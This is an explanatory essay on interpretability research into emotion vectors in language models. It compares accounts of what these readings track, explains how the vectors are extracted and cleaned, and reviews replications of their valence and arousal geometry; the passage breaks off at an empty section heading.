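# Do emotion representations inside language models follow the emotion that matters in a conversation?

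## What it means to read an emotion inside a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. Researchers can find patterns in this activity that correspond to emotion concepts. For example, one pattern grows strong on passages about fear, and another on passages about calm. Each pattern is called an emotion vector, and its strength at a particular word is called a reading. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and showed that these vectors influence what the model writes. It is harder to tell what a reading follows, because a high reading for "sad" could come from the word "sad" in the text, the grief of the person typing,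 or the tone of a reply that the model has not yet begun.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each one a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a running sum and calls it the residual stream. The list is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. One of these becomes the next token, and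 the process repeats.

Every token has a residual stream of its own, so the model needs a way to get information from one stream to another. Attention does this. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and a head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the present one. At token *i*, the output of a head is

sum over all tokens *j* up to *i* of: A(*i*, *j*) × W x(*j*)

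Here x(*j*) is the residual stream at token *j*, W is a matrix that determines what to copy and where to write it, and A(*i*, *j*) is the weight the head at token *i* puts on token *j*. For each *i*, the weights add up to 1. In "Ana got her diagnosis on Monday, and on Tuesday she went to work", a head at "she" can put nearly all its weight on "Ana" and "diagnosis" and almost none on the days of the week.

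A language model can store a summary of a clause's sentiment, its positive or negative tone, at the comma that follows it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them feels about a gala. Its attention heads drew much of the answer from the comma after a phrase like "John hates parties". When the researchers swapped the information at the commas and left the preceding words alone, the model's preference for the right answer weakened by 37%. Swapping the information at those words and leaving the commas alone weakened it by 38%. A high sentiment reading at a neutral token is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of a lasting mood, because it may only reflect the preceding clause.

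Because attention can retrieve an emotion from an earlier token, the emotion can be missing from the readings for many tokens and still affect a later sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this just-in-time recall with the way brains carry a state through time, which relies on ongoing activity.

### Concepts as directions

A list of three numbers defines an arrow in ordinary space, and a list of several thousand defines an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes a concept as one particular direction in that space. The design of the residual stream makes this plausible, because layers write to it by adding and read from it by taking weighted sums, which measure how far one arrow points along another. If an early layer adds the same arrow whenever the text turns sad, any later layer can detect it with a weighted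 sum. Emotion vectors require only a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a strong version, which covers all or nearly all features.

To take a reading, a researcher multiplies the residual stream x at one token, number by number, with the emotion vector v and adds up the products:

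reading = x · v

If the emotion vector v has length 1, its dot product with the activity x is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction, near zero when they are close to perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by the length of x gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. An emotion vector used this way is a probe, a simple tool for measuring something in a model's internal activity. Many probes are classifiers that researchers fit to activity from texts with known labels.

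A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They add the vector to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength, and see whether the output changes. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged (*From Weights to Activations*, 2026). In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, towards one of six emotions at the last token of the user's message. The replies expressed the intended emotion in 91.22% of cases, without any instruction to do so.

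Even a vector that passes both tests may represent more than the emotion. Models pack more concepts into the residual stream than it has dimensions, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction from limited data can pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept by chance. If most of the sad stories in a sample take place at funerals, the "sad" vector will partly represent funerals. A single direction may also miss part of a concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility for sentiment, using pairs of texts that keep the event fixed while varying the sentiment and the manner of use.

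### A chat as one text

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human writing. In post-training, they adjust it on dialogues to make its replies more helpful and accurate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training leaves the format of the task unchanged. A conversation is still a single document, laid out like a script, with the label "Human" before each message from the user and "Assistant" before each reply. The model continues the script after the last "Assistant:", and the user sees the continuation as an answer. The colon in that label, the Assistant colon, is the last token before the reply, so it is a natural place to look for signs of what the reply will be like. The same layers process both speakers' words, and the layout reserves no place specifically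 for the Assistant's emotions.

Emotions are relevant to a language model because they affect what people write. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Sonnet 4.5 study, gives the example that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Marks and colleagues use a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who secretly wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology, and on this view the Assistant is another character.

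This argument gives us reason to expect a model to represent the emotion of whoever is speaking or acting at the moment, since that emotion affects the next words. It gives us much less reason to expect the model to keep one speaker's emotion active through a passage about something else, especially when attention can retrieve that emotion later.

Representing an emotion concept is also different from feeling the emotion. A cheerful novelist, for example, can work out what a grieving widow would do next. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent hunger and fatigue, and they leave open whether a model could have experiences of any kind. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that the strongest evidence supports emotion concepts but not complete artificial emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*,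 adds that emotion in living creatures reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, and does not find that reorganisation in the Claude results.

### Five things a reading of sadness could follow

Suppose a user writes: "My dog died this morning. I'm all right. Could you list the planets for my son's homework?" The Assistant offers a sentence of sympathy, then lists the planets, while a researcher measures the activation of the "sad" vector at every token. At least five things could determine that measurement.

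- The word "sad". In this conversation the reading would stay flat, because the word never appears. It would rise on "a sad excuse for a sandwich" and on "I'm not sad". A word like this is a surface cue: it often accompanies an emotion but does not settle which emotion the writer means.
- A sad situation. The reading would rise around "died", no matter whose dog it was or how its owner took the news.
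- The user's sadness. Now "I'm all right" matters, since it could be true or a brave face. If the user had instead mentioned the death of a neighbour's dog that she never liked, the situation would still be sad and this reading should be low.
- The tone of the coming reply. This would show at the Assistant colon. People tend to answer grief with gentleness more than with grief of their own, so the "sad" reading could drop there even though the user is suffering.
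- A lasting mood. The reading would stay up for one speaker even at "Jupiter" and "Saturn", where the text has nothing to do with the dog. The term for this is a lasting state.

Ordinary writing rarely separates these five candidates. When someone in mourning describes a death, uses the word "sad" and gets a sombre answer, a vector that follows any one of the five would have a high value somewhere in the exchange. Researchers need texts in which the candidates differ to find out which one a vector follows.

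Sofroniew and colleagues say their vectors follow the operative emotion at each token, which is the emotion most relevant to processing the present words and predicting the next ones, whoever it belongs to. At "died" that is presumably sadness. At the colon after "Assistant" it may be tenderness, and at "Jupiter" there may be no significant emotion. If the user had asked for a story about a furious king, anger would be operative during the king's speeches, even though neither the user nor the Assistant was angry. According to Anthropic's summary, the vectors temporarily follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story, and may return to Claude's afterwards.

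The weak point in the definition is the word "relevant". If a high reading counts as proof that an emotion was relevant, no observation could count against the claim. For a fair test, researchers have to decide from the text alone which emotion matters at which token, before looking at the readings.

### Research before 2026

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which were favourable. The network had no attention and carried everything forward in one running state. One of its 4,096 units followed sentiment so closely that a threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. The unit's value rose and fell with the local sentiment within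 a review, and holding it at a positive or negative value made the network write reviews with that sentiment. Tigges and colleagues later found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are transformers, the attention-based design of current language models. They needed as few as 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives to find it. They also tested 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the reading at the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they computed the direction. The reading reflected the word itself in the early layers and something closer to its meaning in context in the later ones.

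In 2025 several groups moved from studying sentiment to studying separate emotions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, gave ten open models people's own descriptions of emotional events and asked the models to name the emotion. Linear probes showed that the answer was largely settled by the middle layers, where attention gathers information from emotionally important words. Strengthening a model's representation of personal responsibility shifted its answers from sadness to guilt. This study measured how models recognize emotion when asked about it directly. Wang and colleagues studied how models express it. They described everyday events without emotion words, gave instructions to reply with a particular emotion, and took vectors from the resulting activity. They also traced the neurons and attention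 heads involved, and adjusting these directly raised the success rate for expressing the intended emotion to 99.65%. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found similar emotion directions across English tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories, in both base and instruction-trained models. The directions matched those from synthetic text with average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, although probes in the shared space identified the right emotion only 39% to 47% of the time. Reichman and colleagues averaged activity over whole sentences, while the other two groups worked mainly at the last token of the prompt. Neither method shows how the measured emotion changes from word to word when two speakers in a conversation have different emotions.

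## Four accounts of what the readings follow

The first three accounts are competing explanations for why a "sad" reading rises at one word and falls at the next. The vector may respond to words that usually accompany sadness, to whichever emotion matters most for the text at that point, or to one speaker's mood, which outlasts the sentence that caused it. The fourth account, which is compatible with any of these, is that a model can track emotions, but that doing so does not amount to having a functional version of them.

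### Surface cues

On the surface-cue account, an emotion vector responds to whatever tends to appear near that emotion in the training text, without representing that anyone feels it. Similarly, someone who barely reads Spanish can pick out the angry emails in a Spanish inbox by looking for capital letters, exclamation marks and a few swear words, though the vector uses far more cues.

The usual ways of finding emotion features don't rule out features that respond only to emotion words. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, had a Google model write about 300,000 short dialogues, with instructions to convey one of six emotions vividly throughout. They ran the dialogues through two Llama models, counted how often each neuron fired on each emotion, and kept the 1% that fired most selectively. A neuron that fires only at "furious" and "livid" would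 pass this selection as easily as one that fires whenever a character suffers an injustice. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, credits Lee and colleagues with the worry that such neurons respond to related words or sentence patterns. In the limitations section of their published paper, Lee and colleagues raise different concerns, about its six emotion categories and its use of text alone.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, raises a more general objection that when a probe finds sadness in "I was devastated by the loss", it may have detected the loss or only the word "devastated". A dataset full of such sentences cannot show which. Keeman compares this to a depression questionnaire that only identifies patients who say "I am depressed". In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) argues that steering has the same problem. If adding a "desperate" vector changes a model's behaviour, the cause could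 be a representation of desperation or just the vocabulary that surrounds the word.

The narrowest form of the account covers only words that name emotions, and it fits the Claude vectors badly. Keeman lists the stories behind those vectors among the materials that mark the emotion with words, but Sofroniew and colleagues told the model that wrote the stories never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. The account is stronger if it includes everything else that comes with emotions in fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues also asked for body language, tone of voice and setting, so the 1,200 stories about anger probably contain many details such as slammed doors, and the "angry" vector could be following those details.

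Evidence against the account has to come from texts that contain the cue or the emotion but not both. If the account is wrong, the reading should stay low when a text names an emotion that nobody in it feels, and rise when events alone convey the emotion. Keeman wrote stories of the second kind for both papers. The stories leave out emotion words but cannot leave out every cue, since a story about grief may still need an urn or a hospital bed.

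### The operative emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues call their readings "locally scoped" and contrast them with human emotions. A person who has just had devastating news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but on the operative-emotion account, the "sad" reading falls at that sentence unless the sadness still affects how the text will continue. An Assistant can therefore sound gentle for a whole conversation without having a gentle mood. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the same emotion concept may be activated again at each step, perhaps because attention retrieves it from the earlier text.

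On this account, the operative emotion is usually the user's while the model reads the user's message and the Assistant's while the model writes the reply. The same vectors represent each in turn, and none is specific to the Assistant.

Late-layer readings that followed a word whose meaning the context cancels would count against the account, as would readings that mirrored the user's panic during a calm reply or stayed high where the emotion makes no difference to the text. Researchers could test whether the emotion makes a difference without using the vectors. They could change "died" to "turned five" in a user's opening message and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the later sentences. If those probabilities hardly change but the "sad" reading still differs between the two versions, the reading is following something other than the operative emotion.

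### A lasting or self-directed state

This account combines two claims, persistence and ownership, and either could be true without the other. Persistence means the model keeps representing an emotion while the text is about something else. Ownership means the representation belongs to someone in particular, and the most interesting candidate is the Assistant.

The best argument for persistence comes from long tasks. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, point out that a model working on a long task meets many setbacks, and after each one it has to keep going, change its approach, ask for help or give up. In people, frustration helps with this choice by signalling that an approach is failing. Jhaveri and colleagues expect models to develop something similar, which they call functional welfare. They define it as the welfare-like behaviours and dispositions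 that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals.

They propose three tests for attributing such a state. First, several measures of it should agree. Second, it should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Third, if researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) to shift the state, the new version should still differ from the original when both receive the same conversation history. This test needs two different models because identical copies of a model compute the same activity from the same text, so they cannot be in different moods.

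A model could pass all three tests without a lasting state in the strict sense. It could look up its earlier failures whenever they mattered, while the "frustrated" reading stayed flat in between. In *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) treat emotional state in roughly this way, as something a model infers from sparse cues that remain relevant after the topic shifts. They look for the attention heads that pick up those cues. Evidence that the past affects later behaviour is therefore weaker support for a lasting state than evidence that a representation stays active throughout.

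Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) focus on ownership in *The Pain Axis*. They say a representation of pain must present the pain as happening now and "to me", which excludes information about a future harm or someone else's suffering. They report a direction in open models that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. This signal could still vanish as soon as the harm stops, so it would be evidence of ownership but not of persistence.

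Asking a model to rate its own state in a welfare assessment presupposes something of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, combines automated interviews about the model's circumstances with emotion probes on questions about them. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as having a "stable and mildly positive perception of its own circumstances", and reported its "self-rated sentiment". Such a rating is informative only if it describes something about the Assistant that holds beyond the answer, which could be a continuous state or a settled disposition to give a certain kind of answer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the more deflationary possibility that a system with no good or bad states has learned from its training data to respond as if it had them.

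It would be evidence against persistence if the readings returned to their usual level whenever the topic changed, and against ownership if the same vector responded equally to the user, the Assistant and a fictional character as each took a turn. Neither result would be conclusive, because the vector might be the wrong thing to measure. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that their probes could have missed a lasting state, which a model might represent non-linearly or keep in the stored information that attention reads. This makes the account the hardest of the four to refute, at least until its defenders specify where the state should be found.

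### One conversation, three predictions

In an invented conversation, a user writes, "My dog died this morning." The Assistant replies, and the user asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up column B. After getting it, the user writes, "The radio is playing a song that goes 'I'm so happy'. Today of all days." The table gives the average reading each account predicts for each user message in the model's later layers. For the lasting-state account, the state is the user's grief.

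| Account | The dog's death | The spreadsheet formula | The song lyric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Sadness high, happiness low | Both low | Sadness low, happiness high |
| Operative emotion | Sadness high, happiness low | Both low | Sadness high, happiness low |
| Lasting state | Sadness high, happiness low | Sadness high, happiness low | Sadness high, happiness low |

The message about the dog cannot distinguish between the accounts, because "died" is a cue for sadness, describes a sad event and gives the user a reason to grieve. The request for a formula isolates the lasting state, and the lyric isolates surface cues.

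The lyric is useful only because "Today of all days" makes it clear that the user has not cheered up. Without those words, the line might be a sign of recovery, and nobody could say in advance which emotion was operative. If the "sad" reading is slightly raised at the formula request, the model may be preparing to open its reply with a kind word, which would make sadness operative after all. It would be better to measure at a token in the middle of the formula, "=SUM(B2:B50)", where the correct next character is the same whether the user is grieving or cheerful.

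Nothing in this conversation happens to the Assistant, so a self-directed signal like the one Tagliabue and colleagues report should stay low throughout, even at "died". A test for that signal would need the user to criticize the Assistant harshly, for instance by calling its formula worthless and its help a waste of time.

### Concept without emotion

Goldenberg and his co-author James Gross could accept any row of this table. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person responds to it. Even a vector that followed the operative emotion perfectly would be evidence only about interpretation. In their view, Sofroniew and colleagues may have found the model's learned concepts of emotions rather than the states those concepts refer to.

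Neither Goldenberg nor Gross treats the lack of a body or of conscious feeling as disqualifying. They would change their minds if emotion-like representations produced a sustained reorganisation across several kinds of processing, beyond a shift in the probability of the next token. This standard is demanding. If a "desperate" vector made a desperate act more likely, they would still ask whether it had changed how the model takes in and weighs information, as well as its output.

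### Where the accounts part

The first three accounts disagree on four points, and a single experiment usually bears on only one or two of them.

- Words or meaning. Negation and quotation test this most directly, because they keep the emotion word and change what it contributes. The answer may also depend on the layer. The earlier work on sentiment in GPT-2 suggests that a reading can follow the word in early layers and its meaning in later ones, so two studies that measure at different depths could both be right.
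- The reader's turn or the writer's. The Assistant colon is the same token in every conversation, so it has no emotional wording of its own. On the operative-emotion account, the reading there should resemble the coming reply more than the message before it.
- Whose emotion. If two speakers swap lines, an emotion that belongs to the role of present speaker should move with the lines. An emotion that belongs to the Assistant should not appear when the user says the same thing.
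- How long it lasts. The lasting-state account requires a raised reading through text that the emotion does not affect. If the reading falls during the formula and returns at the lyric, that fits retrieval by attention better than a continuous mood.

Steering can show that a vector affects what the model writes, but this helps less to distinguish the accounts because all four allow for it. For example, a vector for the vocabulary of despair could also push a model towards writing desperate sentences, which could then lead it to make desperate decisions.

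## How emotion vectors are extracted and checked

To extract an emotion vector, researchers run a model on many texts that convey one emotion, average its internal activity, and subtract the average for texts that convey other emotions. The vector can also capture any other difference between the two groups of texts, so the choice of texts matters as much as the calculation.

### From stories to vectors

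Sofroniew and colleagues started with their 171 emotion words, from "afraid" and "joyful" to "droopy" and "smug", and 100 story topics. In one topic a neighbour wants to put up a fence, and in another two coworkers spend three hours stuck in an elevator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of topic and emotion, 205,200 in total.

Every emotion appears with every topic, so the collection has both calm and desperate stories about an eviction notice. This keeps the vectors from encoding topics. A "sad" vector drawn mostly from funeral stories, for example, would also encode funerals.

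Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the stories conveyed their emotions despite the ban on naming them. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the same design and read 300 of them. The intended emotion was clear in 298 of the 300, and none contained its own emotion word.

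The sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published share the kind of stock details the surface-cue account relies on. Two of the five "nervous" characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and in two of the five "surprised" stories someone's jaw goes slack.

Claude then read each story while the researchers recorded its residual stream x(t) at every token t. They averaged from the 50th token to the last token, T, because the emotion should be apparent by the 50th:

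h = [x(50) + x(51) + … + x(T)] / (T − 49)

Averaging h over the 1,200 stories for emotion e gives the emotion mean, μ(e). The average of all 171 emotion means is the grand mean, m, and subtracting it gives a raw vector:

u(e) = μ(e) − m

The grand mean contains what all the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction about a character with feelings. The raw vector keeps only what distinguishes one emotion from the average of all the emotions on the list.

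Raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on neutral dialogues, in which a person asks for something like a piece of code and an AI supplies it without so much as a "Great question!". They then found the principal components of the activity. The first principal component of a set of points is the direction in which the points vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Directions that vary a lot in unemotional text presumably encode something other than emotion. Hollowell suggests word frequency, length and formatting, though nobody has measured this. Sofroniew and colleagues took just enough components, p(1) to p(K), to account for 50% of the variance, and removed them from every raw vector:

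v(e) = u(e) − sum over *k* from 1 to K of: (u(e) · p(*k*)) p(*k*)

Each term in the sum is the part of the raw vector that lies along one component. Removing these parts prevents activity along the K components from affecting the reading x · v(e).

The procedure gives a separate set of vectors for each layer. Most of the Claude results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the vectors seem to represent the emotion that influences the next words. Anthropic has not said how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has.

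Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings on the original stories were highest where the text expresses the emotion or lets the reader infer it. They also multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, a technique called the logit lens. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely". These results show that the vectors relate to the right vocabulary, but the surface-cue account would also predict this.

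### A toy example

Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers and the list had only three emotions. The grand mean of the three emotion means below is (2, 2, 3). Suppose the neutral dialogues vary mainly in the third number, so cleaning sets the third number of each vector to zero.

| Emotion | Emotion mean | Raw vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (4, 1, 2) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
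| Calm | (0, 1, 2) | (−2, −1, −1) | (−2, −1, 0) |
| Happy | (2, 4, 5) | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |

Let the third number stand for short sentences, which the happy stories happen to contain more often. Now a user types, "He's in the house. Send someone. Now." At the last token the activity is (3, 1, 9). The raw vectors give these readings:

- afraid: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 9 × (−1) = −4
- calm: 3 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) + 9 × (−1) = −16
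- happy: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 9 × 2 = 20

"Happy" scores highest, at 20, but 18 of those points come from sentence length. With the cleaned vectors, "afraid" scores 5, "happy" scores 2 and "calm" scores −7. Scaling every vector to length 1 would not change the ranking before or after cleaning.

Cleaning can remove information about the emotion itself. If happy people do write shorter sentences, the third number partly reflected happiness, and the cleaned vector has lost that information. Cleaning also fails to remove any cue that hardly varies in the neutral text. Sweaty palms, for example, do not come up when someone asks for help with code, so none of the main components will represent them, and they stay in the "nervous" vector.

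Cleaning matters less in practice than in this example. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced some of the fluctuation between tokens, but that their main findings also held with the raw vectors. In the open model Hollowell studied, cleaning removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance.

A vector also depends on the other emotions in the list. Without "happy" in the example, the grand mean would be (2, 1, 2) and the raw "afraid" vector would be (2, 0, 0), which no longer points away from happiness. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, applied nearly the same procedure to Llama-3.1-8B with 23 emotions and 125 stories for each. Its grand mean averages 23 emotions instead of 171, so its vectors would differ from those for the full list even with the same model and stories.

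Comparing readings across emotions, as the example does, is also riskier in a real model. Much of a model's activity is common to all text, and this common part adds a different constant to each emotion's reading. Hollowell had this problem with twelve user messages from the Claude study, which each evoke one emotion without naming it. The intended emotion never had the highest reading at the end of the message. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading over the twelve messages, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in every case. Hollowell had changed the scoring after the first attempt failed, and so treats this result only as a clue. Comparing one vector's readings at different tokens, or in two versions of a text, is safer because the constant cancels out.

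### Other recipes

The most direct alternative is to replace the generated stories with text by people. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) takes eight emotion directions from 7,417 examples in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human readers labelled by emotion. It subtracts the mean of the other seven emotions rather than the grand mean, but this makes no difference to the direction. If m is the average of all eight means, then

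μ(e) − (8m − μ(e)) / 7 = (8/7) × (μ(e) − m)

so the vector is only one-seventh longer. The texts make a bigger difference. Comments by many people are free of one model's stock gestures, but nobody stopped their writers from using emotion words, and nobody gave every emotion the same topics. A vector for anger from such comments could partly represent the word "angry" or whatever people were arguing about.

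Researchers can also give a model the same question under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), one asking for an angry answer and the other for a calm one, and take the difference in the model's activity. Wang and colleagues used a version of this approach when they instructed Llama to reply with particular emotions. It suits steering because the activity is recorded when the model is about to produce the emotion or is already producing it. However, the vector may also represent obeying an instruction, playing a part, or the word "angry" itself, which appears in one of the prompts.

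*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared emotion vectors extracted while models wrote emotional stories with vectors extracted while models read finished passages. The vectors from writing were further apart in all seven models that allowed a comparison. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the average cosine similarity between different emotions was 0.36 for writing and 0.67 for reading. But the writing condition averaged ten stories, measured halfway through each, while the reading condition averaged three passages, measured at the last token, so the difference may not be due to writing itself. Well-separated vectors could also still represent the instructions that produced them.

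Logistic regression also uses labelled activity, but it finds the directions that best classify that activity by emotion. It gives each emotion a weight vector w(e) and a constant b(e), and computes the score w(e) · x + b(e) for an activity x. It converts the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels likely. A difference of means includes every average difference between the texts in proportion to its size, whereas logistic regression can put a large weight on a tiny quirk that reliably separates the classes. The risk is greater when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 4,608 dimensions, so a linear classifier could almost certainly fit 1,000 stories perfectly even with random labels. Testing on held-out stories exposes that kind of fit, but not a quirk that the held-out stories share.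 Sofroniew and colleagues suspected this sort of overfitting in a probe they trained to detect lasting states.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without emotion labels, to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then search the dictionary for features that are active on emotional text. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues that found emotion features this way and used them to steer a model's tone. But with thousands of features, the best match for "sad" may be a feature for tears or hospitals. The dictionary may also split sadness into several features, so that one becomes inactive while the others stay active. The Claude vectors are differences of means, although Jeong describes them as coming from sparse autoencoders.

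### The arrangement of the vectors

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (sluggish or calm to highly activated). Terror is unpleasant and high in arousal, while contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. If emotion vectors capture emotions well, the vectors for similar emotions should point in similar directions, and the main differences between vectors should resemble these two scales.

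Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by finding the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first component, which accounts for about 26% of the variance, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second, which accounts for about 15%, separates serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones. They then compared the emotions' positions on these components with human ratings from 1977, which were available for 45 of the emotions. Position on the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. They call the result a "sanity check" and do not find it surprising.

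The paper also reports that opposite emotions, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarities. Some negative similarities are guaranteed, because subtracting the grand mean makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so each vector must point away from at least one other. But the subtraction doesn't determine which pairs are negative, so it is informative that joy points away from sadness rather than from excitement.

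Hollowell's replication used the base version of Gemma 2 27B and followed every step that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed, including the use of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model (layer 31 of 46 in Gemma). The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. These estimates are imprecise because only 45 emotions had ratings. The 95% interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81. The base model was trained only to predict text, so that training alone can produce the structure.

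Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, although the arousal figure almost equals Claude's. The study required each scale to be stable across layers and with shorter lists of emotions, and valence met both requirements but arousal met neither. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43. At layer 26 the correlation was −0.41, and it became reliably positive only from layer 27.

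A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), ran the procedure on six Gemma 2 models, a base version and a version trained to follow instructions at each of three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two models from other families, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It used nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200, and each model wrote a full set.

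| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell, replication | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell, follow-up | Six Gemma 2 models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 at best | 0.17 or 0.45 at best, depending on the stories |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 at best | 0.21 or 0.41 at best, depending on the stories |

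Van der Ben and colleagues report figures from whichever layer gave the highest correlation, while Hollowell used a fixed layer, so the van der Ben figures are inflated by comparison. Still, a valence scale appears in every model tested, even when the method changes substantially. Arousal is much less reliable. Both models in the van der Ben study gave a higher arousal figure on the stories written by Gemma-4-E4B than on those by Apertus-8B, so the difference comes from the stories, not from whether a model was reading its own writing. The Gemma stories may contain more signs of bodily activation, but nobody has checked.

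### How much the details matter

The choice of layer can change a result considerably. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, Hollowell's rule of two-thirds depth gave layer 17 (rounded from 17.33). The arousal correlation was 0.50 at that layer and 0.66 at layer 18. This difference of 0.16 is nearly as large as the apparent improvement from the smallest base model to the largest.

The two-thirds rule may not suit every model either. Apertus-8B had almost no valence scale in the first half of its layers and a strong one from about layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B the scale appeared early and then faded, and on the Apertus stories the correlation was close to zero by layer 18 of 42. Someone who followed the rule on those stories would have measured near layer 28 and might have concluded that Gemma did not represent valence at all.

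Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how far such choices can pull results apart. For each of twelve small models, Jeong computed the similarity between every pair of 21 emotions, 210 pairs in all, and compared the order of the pairs from model to model. In the five model families with well-developed representations, a single fixed procedure gave rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong then looked at vectors from story-writing in two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and varied eight details:

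- the number of prompts;
- the number of stories;
- the randomness of the writing;
- the maximum length;
- the token measured;
- the layer;
- the chat formatting;
- the centring and scaling of the vectors.

Agreement between vectors from the same model dropped to about 0.02 or 0.03, which is almost none. When only the numerical precision changed, from 16-bit to 8-bit, agreement was 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

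The collapse occurred with vectors from writing, so it does not show that vectors from reading are equally fragile. It does show that two studies can get different results for an emotion vector even when the models are the same. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, describe removing the neutral components but do not mention subtracting a grand mean. Omitting that step would hardly affect their valence scale, since a principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean anyway. But it would affect token-by-token readings, because all 171 vectors would share whatever the stories have in common, and their readings would tend to rise and fall together.

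### Why good geometry is not enough

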